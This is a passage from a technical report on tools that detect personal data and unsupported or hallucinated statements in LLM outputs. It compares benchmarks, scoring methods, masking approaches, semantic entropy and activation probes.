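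Many identifiers have no checksum, and patterns for them can match almost any number. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 tutoring sessions that a US platform had redacted with Presidio, an open-source tool that combines pattern rules with a model for names. In about 65% of the redacted messages, Presidio had redacted text that wasn't personal data. In one, it apparently mislabelled the last digits of "9351 / 7 = 1335.8571" as part of a driving licence number. It also missed 159 names, possibly because some weren't capitalised. In the researchers' simulated examples, it found "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia".

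The researchers didn't have the original text, so they used an LLM to infer what each redaction had covered, and people checked a sample of the results. On the resulting dataset, an LLM detector told that the text came from maths lessons had an F1 of 80.2%, compared with 37.9% for Presidio. Mortgage conversations are also full of numbers, so a broker could face the same problem.

### Models that label text

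Names and addresses have no fixed format, so detectors find them with named-entity models, which use the surrounding words to label stretches of text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a downloadable model of this kind with 1.5 billion parameters, detects eight kinds of data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

Privacy Filter scores every token against 33 classes. One class is for ordinary text, and each kind of data has four: the beginning, inside and end of a span, and a single-token span. In "Daniel Webb earns $84,000", if each word is one token, "Daniel" should be classed as the beginning of a private person's name and "Webb" as the end. The software then chooses the highest-scoring valid sequence of classes, so a name can't end before it begins. Like GLiNER Guard, Privacy Filter has no category for incomes, so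 it would miss the $84,000.

These models depend heavily on context. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on short invented examples. The model found 32% of phone numbers that appeared alone, 57% when words such as "is my home landline number" came afterwards, and 92% when the clue came first. It found only 41% of addresses even with a clue in front. In longer texts, a writer first gave an account number a nickname, such as "marigold", and revealed the number later. Recall fell as the distance between the nickname and the number grew. In a spreadsheet, the model could similarly miss a number hundreds of rows below its column heading.

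LLM detectors can handle indirect and partial identifiers better. "The only midwife at the island clinic" may identify someone as surely as a name does, and "card ending 8473" reveals part of an account number. An LLM can also decide which personal details a request needs, so that a privacy tool can mask the rest. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests this ability separately from the ability to find the details.

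LLMs are slower, though, and if an outside company hosts the detector, checking the text exposes it to that company. LLMs also don't reliably report where in the text an item appears, so other software has to search for the item before masking it.

A sensible order is to run pattern rules first, then a named-entity model, and an LLM only on the text that still needs judgement. SurrogateShield follows this order, with a small language model as the last stage. On Jathanna's own test queries, pattern rules alone had an F1 of 65.1%, adding the named-entity model raised it by 31.5 points, and the language model added less than one point. The language model would probably matter more in text with many indirect descriptions.

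### What the 2026 comparisons found

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow (2026) built a benchmark of 13,427 invented records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. They tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records and graded each item by sensitivity. The top grade includes health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

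| Detector | Recall on the most sensitive items | F1 if any overlap counts | F1 if boundaries must match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| GLiNER | 42% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 57% | 51.2% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 59.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 63.6% | 60.2% |

Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, and did worst on the items where a miss would do the most harm. It also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith", compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 and 84% for Claude. Newer language models may do better.

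The gap on sensitive items may be smaller in real text. Vats and colleagues note that invented records often state a religion or illness in distinctive words, which helps language models. Two human annotators also agreed poorly on what was sensitive (kappa = 0.25). Privacy Filter has no category for religion, and its 57% also overstates its performance because much of it came from broad categories such as account numbers.

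In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) tested their company Fastino's model of the same name on 100 legal questions and 100 medical consultations from the SPY benchmark. The model found 72% of the personal data in the legal text and 68% in the medical text, with precision of about 35% in both. Privacy Filter found 64% and 67%, with lower precision (25% and 27%).

Precision is low partly because SPY labels only details about the person who wrote the question, as de Bourcy and colleagues point out. If a patient writes that Dr Alan Reyes treated her, flagging his name counts as a false positive. A hospital that also wants to hide doctors' names would count that flag as correct.

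In a study published in October 2026, Hsu and Berlin ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set a threshold for each category so that the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured recall at those thresholds on two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII. Their own detector, built at Cisco with 141 million parameters, had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. On AI4Privacy, it found 97.6% of card numbers, while the best rival found 68.5%. Privacy Filter had higher recall on phone numbers, at 94.8% compared with 90.4%.

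Setting thresholds on real conversations is a good idea, because most business messages contain no personal or confidential data. But the limit on false alarms applied to each category separately, so a company using all 12 could see them on up to 1.2% of conversations. The recall figures also come from invented text, so they don't show how much personal data the detectors would find in real chats.

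The labels also favour Cisco's detector, because GPT-5 Mini assigned them using Cisco's written definitions and the detector was trained on labels made in the same way. Those definitions also determined what counted as a false alarm in the real chats, which may have led to stricter thresholds for rival detectors. With the benchmarks' original labels, Cisco's detector led in 9 comparisons instead of 11.

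### Why one tool gets such different scores

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks. Together with the other studies, this shows how far one tool's F1 can move:

| Test | Tester | What counts as a match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI, the maker | Each token | 96.0% |
| SPY, legal and medical | OpenAI | Each token | 54.5% |
| SPY, medical only | A university researcher | Exact boundaries | 46.4% |
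| SPY, medical only | Fastino, a competitor | Exact boundaries and type | 38.6% |
| REDACT | ServiceNow | Any overlap, with the right type | 51.2% |
| REDACT | ServiceNow | Exact boundaries and type | 17.1% |
| Ukrainian names in general text | A university researcher | Exact boundaries | 2.7% |

Some of the variation comes from differences between label sets. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten datasets, and the best of the eight tools it tested had an F1 of only 13.9%. But 873 of the 3,383 items in the test were financial reporting terms, such as revenue and assets, which a privacy tool doesn't need to find. A tool can also learn a dataset's labels. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training data, its F1 rose from 54.5% to 96.2%. The model had probably learned which names are labelled in SPY, rather than become much better at recognising names in general.

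A detector's score also depends on the matching rule. Suppose a detector masks "12 High" in "12 High Street, Leeds". Exact matching counts this as a failure, while overlap matching counts it as a success, although a reader can still see "Street, Leeds". If the detector masks the whole address and the comma after it, exact matching still counts a failure, even though the address is hidden. Neither rule measures how much information a reader can still see, so a company should also read the masked text.

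Synthetic data can contain labels that no careful reader would choose. AI4Privacy labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. On the same benchmark, the Cisco detector's recall for social security numbers was 92.3% under Cisco's labels and 23.7% under the original ones, for the same predictions.

Language affects scores, but other differences between tests can be mistaken for language effects. OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter reached an F1 of 89.5% on invented Russian text containing personal data, so an inability to read Cyrillic probably doesn't explain its poor result in Uppala's Ukrainian test. That test used general text, on which the model scored only 39.7% even in English. Many names in such text probably belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore. The evidence for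 a language effect is clearer in Hindi. On identifiers that both sets of labels recognised, the Cisco detector found at least 99% in English but only 65% to 77% in Hindi.

OpenAI, Fastino, Cisco, Jathanna and the makers of GLiNER Guard tested their own systems, while Uppala, Jha and the ServiceNow team tested other people's tools. Fastino and Cisco each got the best results on tests they had chosen. OpenAI published a corrected score of 97.4% on PII-Masking-300k, after excluding apparent false alarms that a reviewing model judged to be real personal data. The correction is reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the model's decisions they checked, but it could only raise the score.

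A company choosing a detector will learn more from testing candidates on a few hundred of its own labelled messages than from any of these scores. It can also use those messages to train a model. In Uppala's tests, an older multilingual model outperformed Privacy Filter without further training after learning from about 500 English examples. The older model needed about 1,000 examples for medical text, but only 100 for customer-support messages in French, German or Spanish.

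### Redacting, substituting and restoring

Software can redact the personal data it finds by replacing it with a label such as "[PERSON]". This is simple, but it can remove details the task needs. If a customer asks for help with a letter to her lender, the model may write one signed "[PERSON]".

Substitution uses realistic false values instead. SurrogateShield runs on the user's device, where it detects personal data, replaces each item with an invented one of the same type, sends the altered message to the model, and puts the real values back in the reply. For example, it might replace the customer's name with "Ashley Wise" until the finished letter comes back. An encrypted file on the device records which false value stands for which real one.

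Chat software usually resends earlier messages to the model with each new one, so a tool that cleans only the latest message can expose a name from the first. SurrogateShield keeps two histories, one with real values for the user to read and one with false values for the model.

In Jathanna's test of 1,124 queries, substitution scored 94.9% for similarity in meaning, compared with 81.6% for redaction. The tool detected personal data with an F1 of 98.9%, but Jathanna chose some of its thresholds using the same queries and acknowledges that this may have inflated the result.

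Redacting or substituting personal data doesn't protect anything the detector missed. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) compared three methods on 100 invented documents, such as payslips and bank statements. One redacted the data, one used randomly generated substitutes, and one had a small language model write substitutes for names, addresses and dates. All three left 24.9% of the real values in the text because they relied on the same detector, Privacy Filter, to find them.

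The two researchers conclude that the choice of method doesn't affect privacy, which is true by their measure, the number of real values left in the text. In practice, substitution may offer some extra protection, because a missed name is hard to recognise as real among false names but obvious among placeholders.

Language models can also produce poor substitutes. In an early version of Sadani and Kumar's system, the model replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", copied from an example in its instructions. If two clients in one document both became Alice Johnson, the software couldn't determine which name to restore. The researchers then varied the examples and matched them to the language of each name. The substitutes became more suitable, but the model still copied from a small set of examples. Using the model also raised the average time per document from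 about 1.6 seconds to 41.2 seconds.

### Finding a name is not finding a leak

A personal-data detector identifies what kind of information a text contains. Whether sending it is a leak depends on who receives it and why. Suppose a hospital's assistant drafts the sentence "Maria Lopez's biopsy confirmed lymphoma":

| Recipient | Is it usually acceptable? | What the software has to check |
|---|---|---|
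| The doctor treating her | Yes | The list of staff involved in her care |
| Maria Lopez | Yes | That the account or address is hers |
| Her employer | No, unless she has agreed | A record of her consent |
| Her doctor and employer, in one email | No, unless she has agreed | Every address on the email |

The detector would return the same result in all four cases. As in the PhantomPolicy tests, the text doesn't contain the deciding facts, so other software has to identify the patient, look up each recipient and apply the hospital's rule, within the limits of privacy law.

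Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 letters containing patients' names, and five go to the wrong patient. A perfect name detector would flag all 1,000, so its precision for leaks would be 0.5%, and staff would soon ignore it. Comparing the name in each letter with the name on the recipient's account would flag the five misdirected letters, if the records were correct.

Checking the recipient's access rights isn't always enough to detect exposure. Turner, in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*, reports Microsoft's position that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, checking users' access rights would not have detected the bug. The companies using Copilot had restricted both who could read the emails and what the assistant could process, and the bug broke the second restriction.

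Text can also mention a type of sensitive data without revealing anything about a person, as when a company's hate-speech policy uses the word "religion". An entry such as "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's file does reveal something. REDACT's labels distinguish the two cases, and a detector that ignores the difference will wrongly flag policies and blank forms.

Confidential business information is harder to detect than personal data, and the benchmarks above barely cover it. They include passwords and account numbers, but not planned mergers or unpublished price lists. A company can label documents containing such information and track where their contents go, or give an LLM judge a written description of what is secret. That description is also confidential, so the company has to control who can read the judge's instructions.

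### Details that identify someone together

Removing names doesn't make a text anonymous. Jathanna cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

There are roughly 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and gender (80 years × 365 days × 2 genders). If a ZIP code has 8,000 residents spread evenly across them, the chance that a particular person's combination is unique there is (1 − 1/58,400)^7,999, or about 87%. With 50,000 residents, it is about 42%. Knowing the person's job or employer would narrow the search further.

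A detector that judges each detail separately can miss risky combinations. REDACT puts gender and city in its lowest sensitivity grade, which is reasonable for either one alone. SurrogateShield looks for ten risky combinations, one of which is ZIP code, date of birth and gender together. When it finds one, it warns the user and replaces all the details in it. It detects gender mainly to find these combinations.

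The details may also arrive in different messages. A mortgage customer might give her ZIP code at the start of a conversation, her date of birth ten minutes later and her employer at the end. *CAMP* (2026) lists four existing approaches, including Presidio, that mask each message separately, and proposes masking based on the details revealed over the whole conversation. This requires the software to keep a record of those details. The record is itself sensitive, so the broker should delete it when the conversation ends.

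## Detecting statements that the source documents do not support

An assistant can tell a customer things that aren't in the company's documents. A detector for this kind of hallucination compares the answer with the documents that the system gave the model. This shows whether the documents support the answer, not whether the answer is true, though people often confuse the two.

### Supported and true

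Suppose an airline cuts its full-refund cancellation period from 48 hours to 24 in April but leaves the old policy page in its assistant's search index. In May, a passenger asks about refunds, the search returns the old page, and the assistant tells her she has 48 hours. The reply is false, but a detector that compares it with the retrieved page will pass it because it is grounded in that page. The same detector would have flagged the correct answer of 24 hours.

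Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, call support from the documents "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality".

An outdated document can cause a model to get a question wrong that it answers correctly without the document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They asked each model the questions without any document, then added an outdated one and counted how many correct answers became wrong. For GPT-5.5, 74 of 83 correct medical answers became wrong. The test documents contained little more than a year and the old recommendation, so a full policy page might cause errors less often.

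The prompt's instructions also affect how often models change correct answers. With no instruction to trust the document, a Qwen model changed 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model changed 30%. When the prompt told them to follow the document over what they knew, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. Companies often give RAG assistants an instruction like this to reduce hallucinations, and it works well when the documents are current. In the same study, models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time.

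Putting dates on the documents helped only a little, but stating when the old rule stopped applying helped the larger models much more. On 50 questions where the right answer depended on the date, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer every time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 47 times, or all 50 when the expiry date was in a table. The airline should therefore record when each policy ends, and preferably remove expired pages from the index, because a better detector would not fix the refund answer while the old page is its only evidence.

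### Four ways to check an answer

Some detectors look for signs of model uncertainty, which requires no source documents. Detectors that compare an answer with its sources mostly work in one of four ways.

Suppose a broker's product sheet lists a 25-year term and a minimum deposit of 5% for the Ashdown loan but doesn't mention fees. The assistant writes, "The Ashdown loan has a 25-year term, waives all fees for new nurses until May and needs a 5% deposit."

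One method splits the answer into claims and tests each for entailment, meaning whether the source implies it:

1. Software rewrites the answer as claims that make sense on their own: the loan has a 25-year term, it waives all fees for new nurses until May, and it needs a 5% deposit.
2. It finds the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. An entailment model estimates whether those passages imply the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
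4. The detector flags every claim that the passages don't imply.

Here the detector should flag the claim that the fee is waived, because the sheet neither supports nor contradicts it. A sheet stating that every borrower pays a $900 fee would contradict the claim.

The result depends on how the software splits the answer into claims. If it divided the waiver into two claims, one about nurses and one about May, two of four claims would lack support instead of one of three, and the supported share of the same answer would fall from 67% to 50%. Belikova and Rykov warn that claim-level scores aren't interchangeable unless the systems split answers in the same way.

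MiniCheck, a widely used detector, tests one sentence at a time. According to *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), MiniCheck's developers made some of its training examples by deleting sentences from real documents, so that the documents no longer supported claims they had supported before. Testing whole sentences avoids the splitting problem, but MiniCheck could only accept or reject the entire Ashdown sentence, including its two correct facts.

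The second method gives the whole answer a single score or verdict. This suits a system that has to decide whether to send the answer, but it doesn't show what to correct. It also needs a rule for answers that contain both supported and unsupported statements. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people label each sentence and then gave the answer the strictest of those labels, so one unsupported sentence was enough to fail an otherwise accurate page.

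A third kind of detector marks the unsupported words in an answer. LettuceDetect reads the documents, question and answer together, then labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, much as a named-entity model labels names. It groups neighbouring unsupported tokens into spans. Ideally it would mark "waives all fees for new nurses until May", and the application could delete those words and keep the rest.

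An LLM judge can find and classify unsupported statements. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that makes the supplied context the only trusted evidence. The judge must quote each unsupported passage word for word and classify it as a contradiction, an invented reference or an unsupported addition. Software then searches the answer for each quotation, so the search fails if the judge paraphrases.

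Training can greatly improve a small judge. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on question-answering examples from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Training for the task raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 0.439 to 0.714. GPT-5.4-mini, without such training, scored 0.600.

### Scoring the marked words

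For detectors that mark spans, precision, recall and F1 can be calculated over characters instead of answers. The unsupported part of the Ashdown answer, "waives all fees for new nurses until May", is 40 characters long, including spaces. Suppose a detector flags the 50 characters "has a 25-year term, waives all fees for new nurses". The two spans overlap by 30 characters.

Precision = 30 / 50 = 0.60

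Recall = 30 / 40 = 0.75

Span F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The detector found the false claim, and a person reading the flagged words would probably spot the problem, but it loses a third of the available score because the flagged span starts too early and ends too soon. This helps explain why span scores are usually lower than whole-answer scores. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter detector that scored 0.633 on RAGTruth for spans and 0.848 for whole answers.

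Span F1 also depends on how researchers average it. The large version of LettuceDetect scored 0.644 on RAGTruth's question-answering examples in Dong and colleagues' paper, but 0.833 in Huang and Lane's. This is probably because Dong and colleagues pooled the characters from all the answers, while Huang and Lane scored each answer and averaged the scores. With per-answer scoring, an error-free answer that the detector leaves unmarked seems to count as a perfect 1.

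If a detector correctly marks nothing in seven error-free answers and scores 0.50 on each of three others, its average score is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.85. Pooling the characters from all ten answers would give about 0.50. The average is useful because it counts correctly unmarked answers, but a company that wants to know how well the detector locates errors needs the pooled figure.

### Code, tool output and documents

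Most of these detectors were trained on ordinary prose, but assistants increasingly base their answers on program code, test results and tables. In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues published a benchmark that covers all of these. They started with correct answers and had a language model introduce small errors into about half of them, such as a wrong value or a function that doesn't exist. Because software applied each change, they knew exactly which characters were wrong. They made 74,285 examples this way and added two existing collections, RAGTruth and PsiloQA.

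They also trained a 2-billion-parameter detector, which reached a span F1 of 0.689 on the whole test set. The scores varied widely by source. For comparison, the table includes gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general-purpose model that they used as a judge on the new sources:

| Source of the answers | New 2-billion-parameter detector | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Project documentation | 0.866 | 0.666 |
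| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| PsiloQA | 0.732 | Not tested |
| Output from developer tools | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Code-agent answers | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | Not tested |

LettuceDetect-large, which was trained on documents, scored only 0.172 on code-agent answers. Its precision was 0.112, so almost nine in ten of the characters it flagged were false positives. A better prompt raised gpt-oss-120b's score to 0.212, and the best judge, a model with 550 billion parameters, scored 0.216.

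The judges often marked correct new code as invented because it wasn't in the existing files, even though a bug fix is supposed to add something new. They should instead check whether the fix follows from the developer's request and uses functions that exist. A judge could make the same mistake with a mortgage assistant that calculates a monthly payment from a rate sheet, because the sheet supports the figure but doesn't contain it.

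A detector can also flag a correct reference as invented when it lacks part of the evidence. Kovács and colleagues therefore added function definitions from other files and documentation for external software libraries to the evidence. A company that gives its assistant ten documents but gives its detector only the first three should expect false alarms.

The new detector had a large advantage because it had trained on tens of thousands of errors made in the same way as those in the test. Detectors also catch artificial errors more easily than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on the HaluEval test set. The same method reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which both contain mistakes that models made while trying to answer correctly. The 2-billion-parameter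 detector also did worst on RAGTruth. Its lead on code would probably shrink if the test used mistakes that coding assistants make on their own.

Detection also gets worse when the source documents are long. On TRIVIA+, the trained detector's F1 was 0.702 for source texts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.504 for longer ones. A plain LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.722 to 0.621. Five thousand characters is roughly two pages, and mortgage terms are usually much longer.

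### Recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.50

Kovács and colleagues also tested MiniCheck on whole code-agent answers. It had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. Flagging every answer would have produced the same scores, because 50.3% of the 2,015 answers contained an error.

Allowing for rounding, MiniCheck must have flagged at least 98% of the correct answers. Three other whole-answer detectors in the test had F1 scores from 0.61 to 0.66, slightly lower than the score from flagging every answer.

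F1 depends on the base rate, which here is the share of answers that contain errors. With a base rate of b, flagging every answer scores 2b / (1 + b), which is only about 0.10 if 5% of a company's answers contain errors. Anyone reading a detector's F1 should first work out this score for the same test.

MiniCheck failed on a kind of evidence that its developers hadn't trained it to handle. It can still be useful for comparing sentences with prose documents, which is what it learned to do. In Huang and Lane's tests, it had the best sentence-level F1 on summaries (0.737, compared with 0.726 for GPT-5-mini).

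### How definitions and labels pick the winner

Benchmarks define hallucination differently. Suppose a document says that a branch is in Leeds, and the assistant writes that it is in "Leeds, a city in northern England". RAGTruth would probably class the added words as "baseless" information, its category for content without support in the source. FaithBench, a set of labelled summaries, lets annotators mark an unsupported addition as benign. FActScore checks claims against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, so it would count the addition as supported. A detector that flagged the added words would therefore probably be right under RAGTruth's definition but wrong under FActScore's.

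The ranking of detectors can also depend on whether they are scored on spans or whole sentences. Huang and Lane combined six human-labelled datasets into a benchmark of 6,461 answers, covering tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions. A Llama model trained on RAGTruth scored highest on spans, with 0.518 against 0.498 for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini scored highest on whole sentences from the same answers, with 0.691 against 0.638 for the Llama model.

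The Llama model did best at identifying unsupported spans largely because much of the benchmark resembles its training data. RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the benchmark, including every answer in two of the six tasks. The model scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but 0.357 on summaries from another dataset. GPT-5-mini's scores varied much less from task to task, so it is the safer choice for a company whose documents differ from those in the benchmark.

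A detector can also be biased toward the error rate of its training data. One detector was trained on a set based on PsiloQA, in which 96% of the examples contained errors. At sentence level, it scored highest of all methods (0.906) on a set of summaries where 91% contained errors, and lowest (0.092) on RAGTruth's summaries, where errors were rare.

Even people who agree that a statement is unsupported may mark different words. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark labels characters, words, names or whole sentences. They also compared the spans each annotator marked in 154 answers with those marked by the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.653, or 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A detector that scored 0.65 on those answers would agree with the majority about as well as an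 individual annotator does.

Belikova and Rykov propose an additional measure that counts flagged text as correct if it lies entirely inside a labelled span. This is fairer to a detector that marks "all fees" when the annotator marked the whole clause. But they point out that a detector that flagged one character in each span would get a perfect score, so they recommend reporting this measure alongside a measure of overlap.

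Some labels are wrong. GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 labelled spans in Huang and Lane's benchmark. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. If that is right, GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the genuine errors rather than 75%. But nobody checked the classifications by hand, and GPT-5.4 may be biased in favour of another OpenAI model.

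Using a language model to write the labels creates a larger bias. Chen and colleagues found that an LLM judge had an F1 of 0.692 against human labels but 0.929 against labels from another LLM judge, because the two judges made largely the same mistakes. Human labels also contain errors. Individual annotators on that project were only about 77% accurate, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence.

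### Letting the detector decide what to show

Detection scores don't show what happens when a company puts a detector between the assistant and the customer. Parchiev and colleagues tested this with SIRIN, a free toolkit from Sber AI Lab that they published in August 2026. They attached it to SimpleMem, software that stores facts from a user's past conversations and retrieves them to answer later questions.

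SIRIN can make two checks. Before the model writes anything, the first check assesses whether the retrieved facts are enough to answer the question. After the model has written an answer, the second assesses whether those facts support it. If either check fails, the user gets no answer. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the results were:

| Checks in use | Accuracy of answers shown | Unfaithful answers among those shown | Questions left unanswered |
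|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Before writing only | 72.5% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| After writing only | 68.8% | 12.1% | 20.0% |
| Both | 79.3% | 9.8% | 35.9% |

The checks raise the accuracy of the answers shown from 62.4% to 79.3%, a real improvement for a user who reads only those answers, but they also withhold some correct answers. Without checks, 1,000 questions would produce 624 correct answers and 376 wrong ones. With both checks, the system would show 641 answers, about 508 correct and 133 wrong. The checks would therefore withhold about 243 wrong answers and 116 correct ones. If a perfect detector withheld the same number of answers, 97% of the remaining answers would be correct.

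Even a perfect faithfulness check would miss some of the remaining errors. With both checks, 20.7% of the answers shown were wrong but only 9.8% were unfaithful, so at least 10.9% were wrong even though the retrieved facts supported them. The airline's refund answer was the same kind of error.

How much computation the checks add is harder to judge. Parchiev and colleagues report that the answering model wrote 86.2% fewer tokens because the first check stopped some questions before the model started answering. That is a surprisingly large reduction from skipping 21.2% of questions. On two other memory systems, Mem0 and LightMem, the reductions were 19.8% and 26.0%.

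These figures exclude the computation used by the judge. If 1,000 questions arrive and the first check passes 788 of them, the judge runs 1,788 times, reading the retrieved facts each time. For a system that writes short answers from long documents, the checks could use more computation than they save.

With both checks, accuracy also rose on the other two systems, from 37.8% to 51.0% on Mem0 and from 50.2% to 64.5% on LightMem, but more than a third of questions went unanswered on each. In all three tests, the researchers set the cut-off for each check by ranking the test questions and withholding answers to roughly the worst fifth. A company has to choose its cut-off before the questions arrive, so it could leave a larger or smaller share unanswered than planned.

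## Detecting false statements without a source document

Suppose the mortgage broker's assistant has no product sheets to search and answers from what the model learned in training. A customer asks which federal programme waives the deposit for first-time buyers, and the assistant names the Hearthside Loan, which doesn't exist. A detector that compares answers with supplied documents can't check this one because there is no document. Software can still ask the model the same question several times, examine the model's internal activity as it answers, or look the claim up elsewhere. The first two methods can show that the model is probably guessing but not what the right answer is, because only a lookup brings in outside evidence.

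### Asking the same question several times

LLMs usually pick each word partly at random, so asking a question again can produce a different answer. A model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, while its guesses vary. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording, so "no deposit is needed" and "the scheme waives the deposit" count as the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, according to *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025). The best-known version appears in a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises.

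The version in *HalluScan* (2026) has four steps:

1. The software collects several answers to the same question.
2. An entailment model compares the answers, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates p, the share of the answers in each group.
4. It computes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, by adding up the groups.

Suppose the assistant answers the deposit question ten times. Six answers name the Hearthside Loan, three state that no such programme exists, and one names a state grant. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

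H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers agreed, they would form one group with a share of 1, and H would be −(1 × ln 1) = 0. If all ten had different meanings, H would be ln 10, or about 2.30. The company picks a threshold between these values and flags questions that score above it.

The score shows how much the answers disagree, not which group is right. In this example the largest group is wrong, so choosing the most common answer would still send the customer the invented loan. High entropy can also be a false alarm. For example, ten sensible answers to "What should I ask a mortgage broker?" could have ten different meanings.

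Long replies need a different approach because two samples of a whole page will rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time against 25 other samples, grouping them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy across these groups, so it is 0 when all 25 samples contradict the claim, just as it is when they all support it. A company using this method should also check which group the samples fall into.

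### Errors that the model repeats

If the assistant names the Hearthside Loan all ten times, H is 0, the same as when it gives a correct answer all ten times. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and for about 12% of the hallucinations all ten were identical. Semantic entropy could therefore have caught at most about 88% of the hallucinations in that test, unless it also flagged every question on which the model was completely consistent.

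As models improve, errors they repeat across samples may make up a growing share of their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but that repeated errors stayed about as common or became more so. All four types of detector in the study struggled with repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection, because different models often repeat different errors.

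Rewording the question can expose some errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become correct when the question is reworded from those that recur whatever the wording. If the assistant no longer mentions the Hearthside Loan when the customer asks "Can I buy my first home with no deposit?", its earlier answer may be wrong. If it names the loan every time, reviewers can find the error only by checking outside evidence.

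### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an answer is false. To train one, a company asks the model questions with known answers, marks each reply right or wrong, and saves the activations from one layer at one point in the text. Training software then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted totals separate wrong replies from right ones.

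*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the formula for a simple probe as p = σ(w · u), where u is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and σ converts their weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a three-number example with activations of 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5 and weights of 1, −2 and 0.4, the weighted sum is 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.4. Since σ(2.4) = 1 / (1 + e^−2.4) ≈ 0.92, the probe estimates a 92% chance that the reply is false.

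Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes. A probe takes one multiplication per activation, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to generate several complete answers. A probe can also run on the question alone, before the model starts answering, so the assistant could search for a document or pass the customer to a person instead of guessing.

To use a probe, the company needs access to the model's activations, so it generally has to run the model itself or choose one with downloadable weights. A broker who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic receives text but not activations. Each probe also works with only one model, so replacing the model means training a new probe.

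Researchers usually evaluate these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored 90% to 93% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at least 99.7% on questions from HaluEval. The HaluEval result deserves little weight because the dataset's artificial errors are unusually easy to detect. Replacing the simple probe with a small neural network changed the score by no more than one point.

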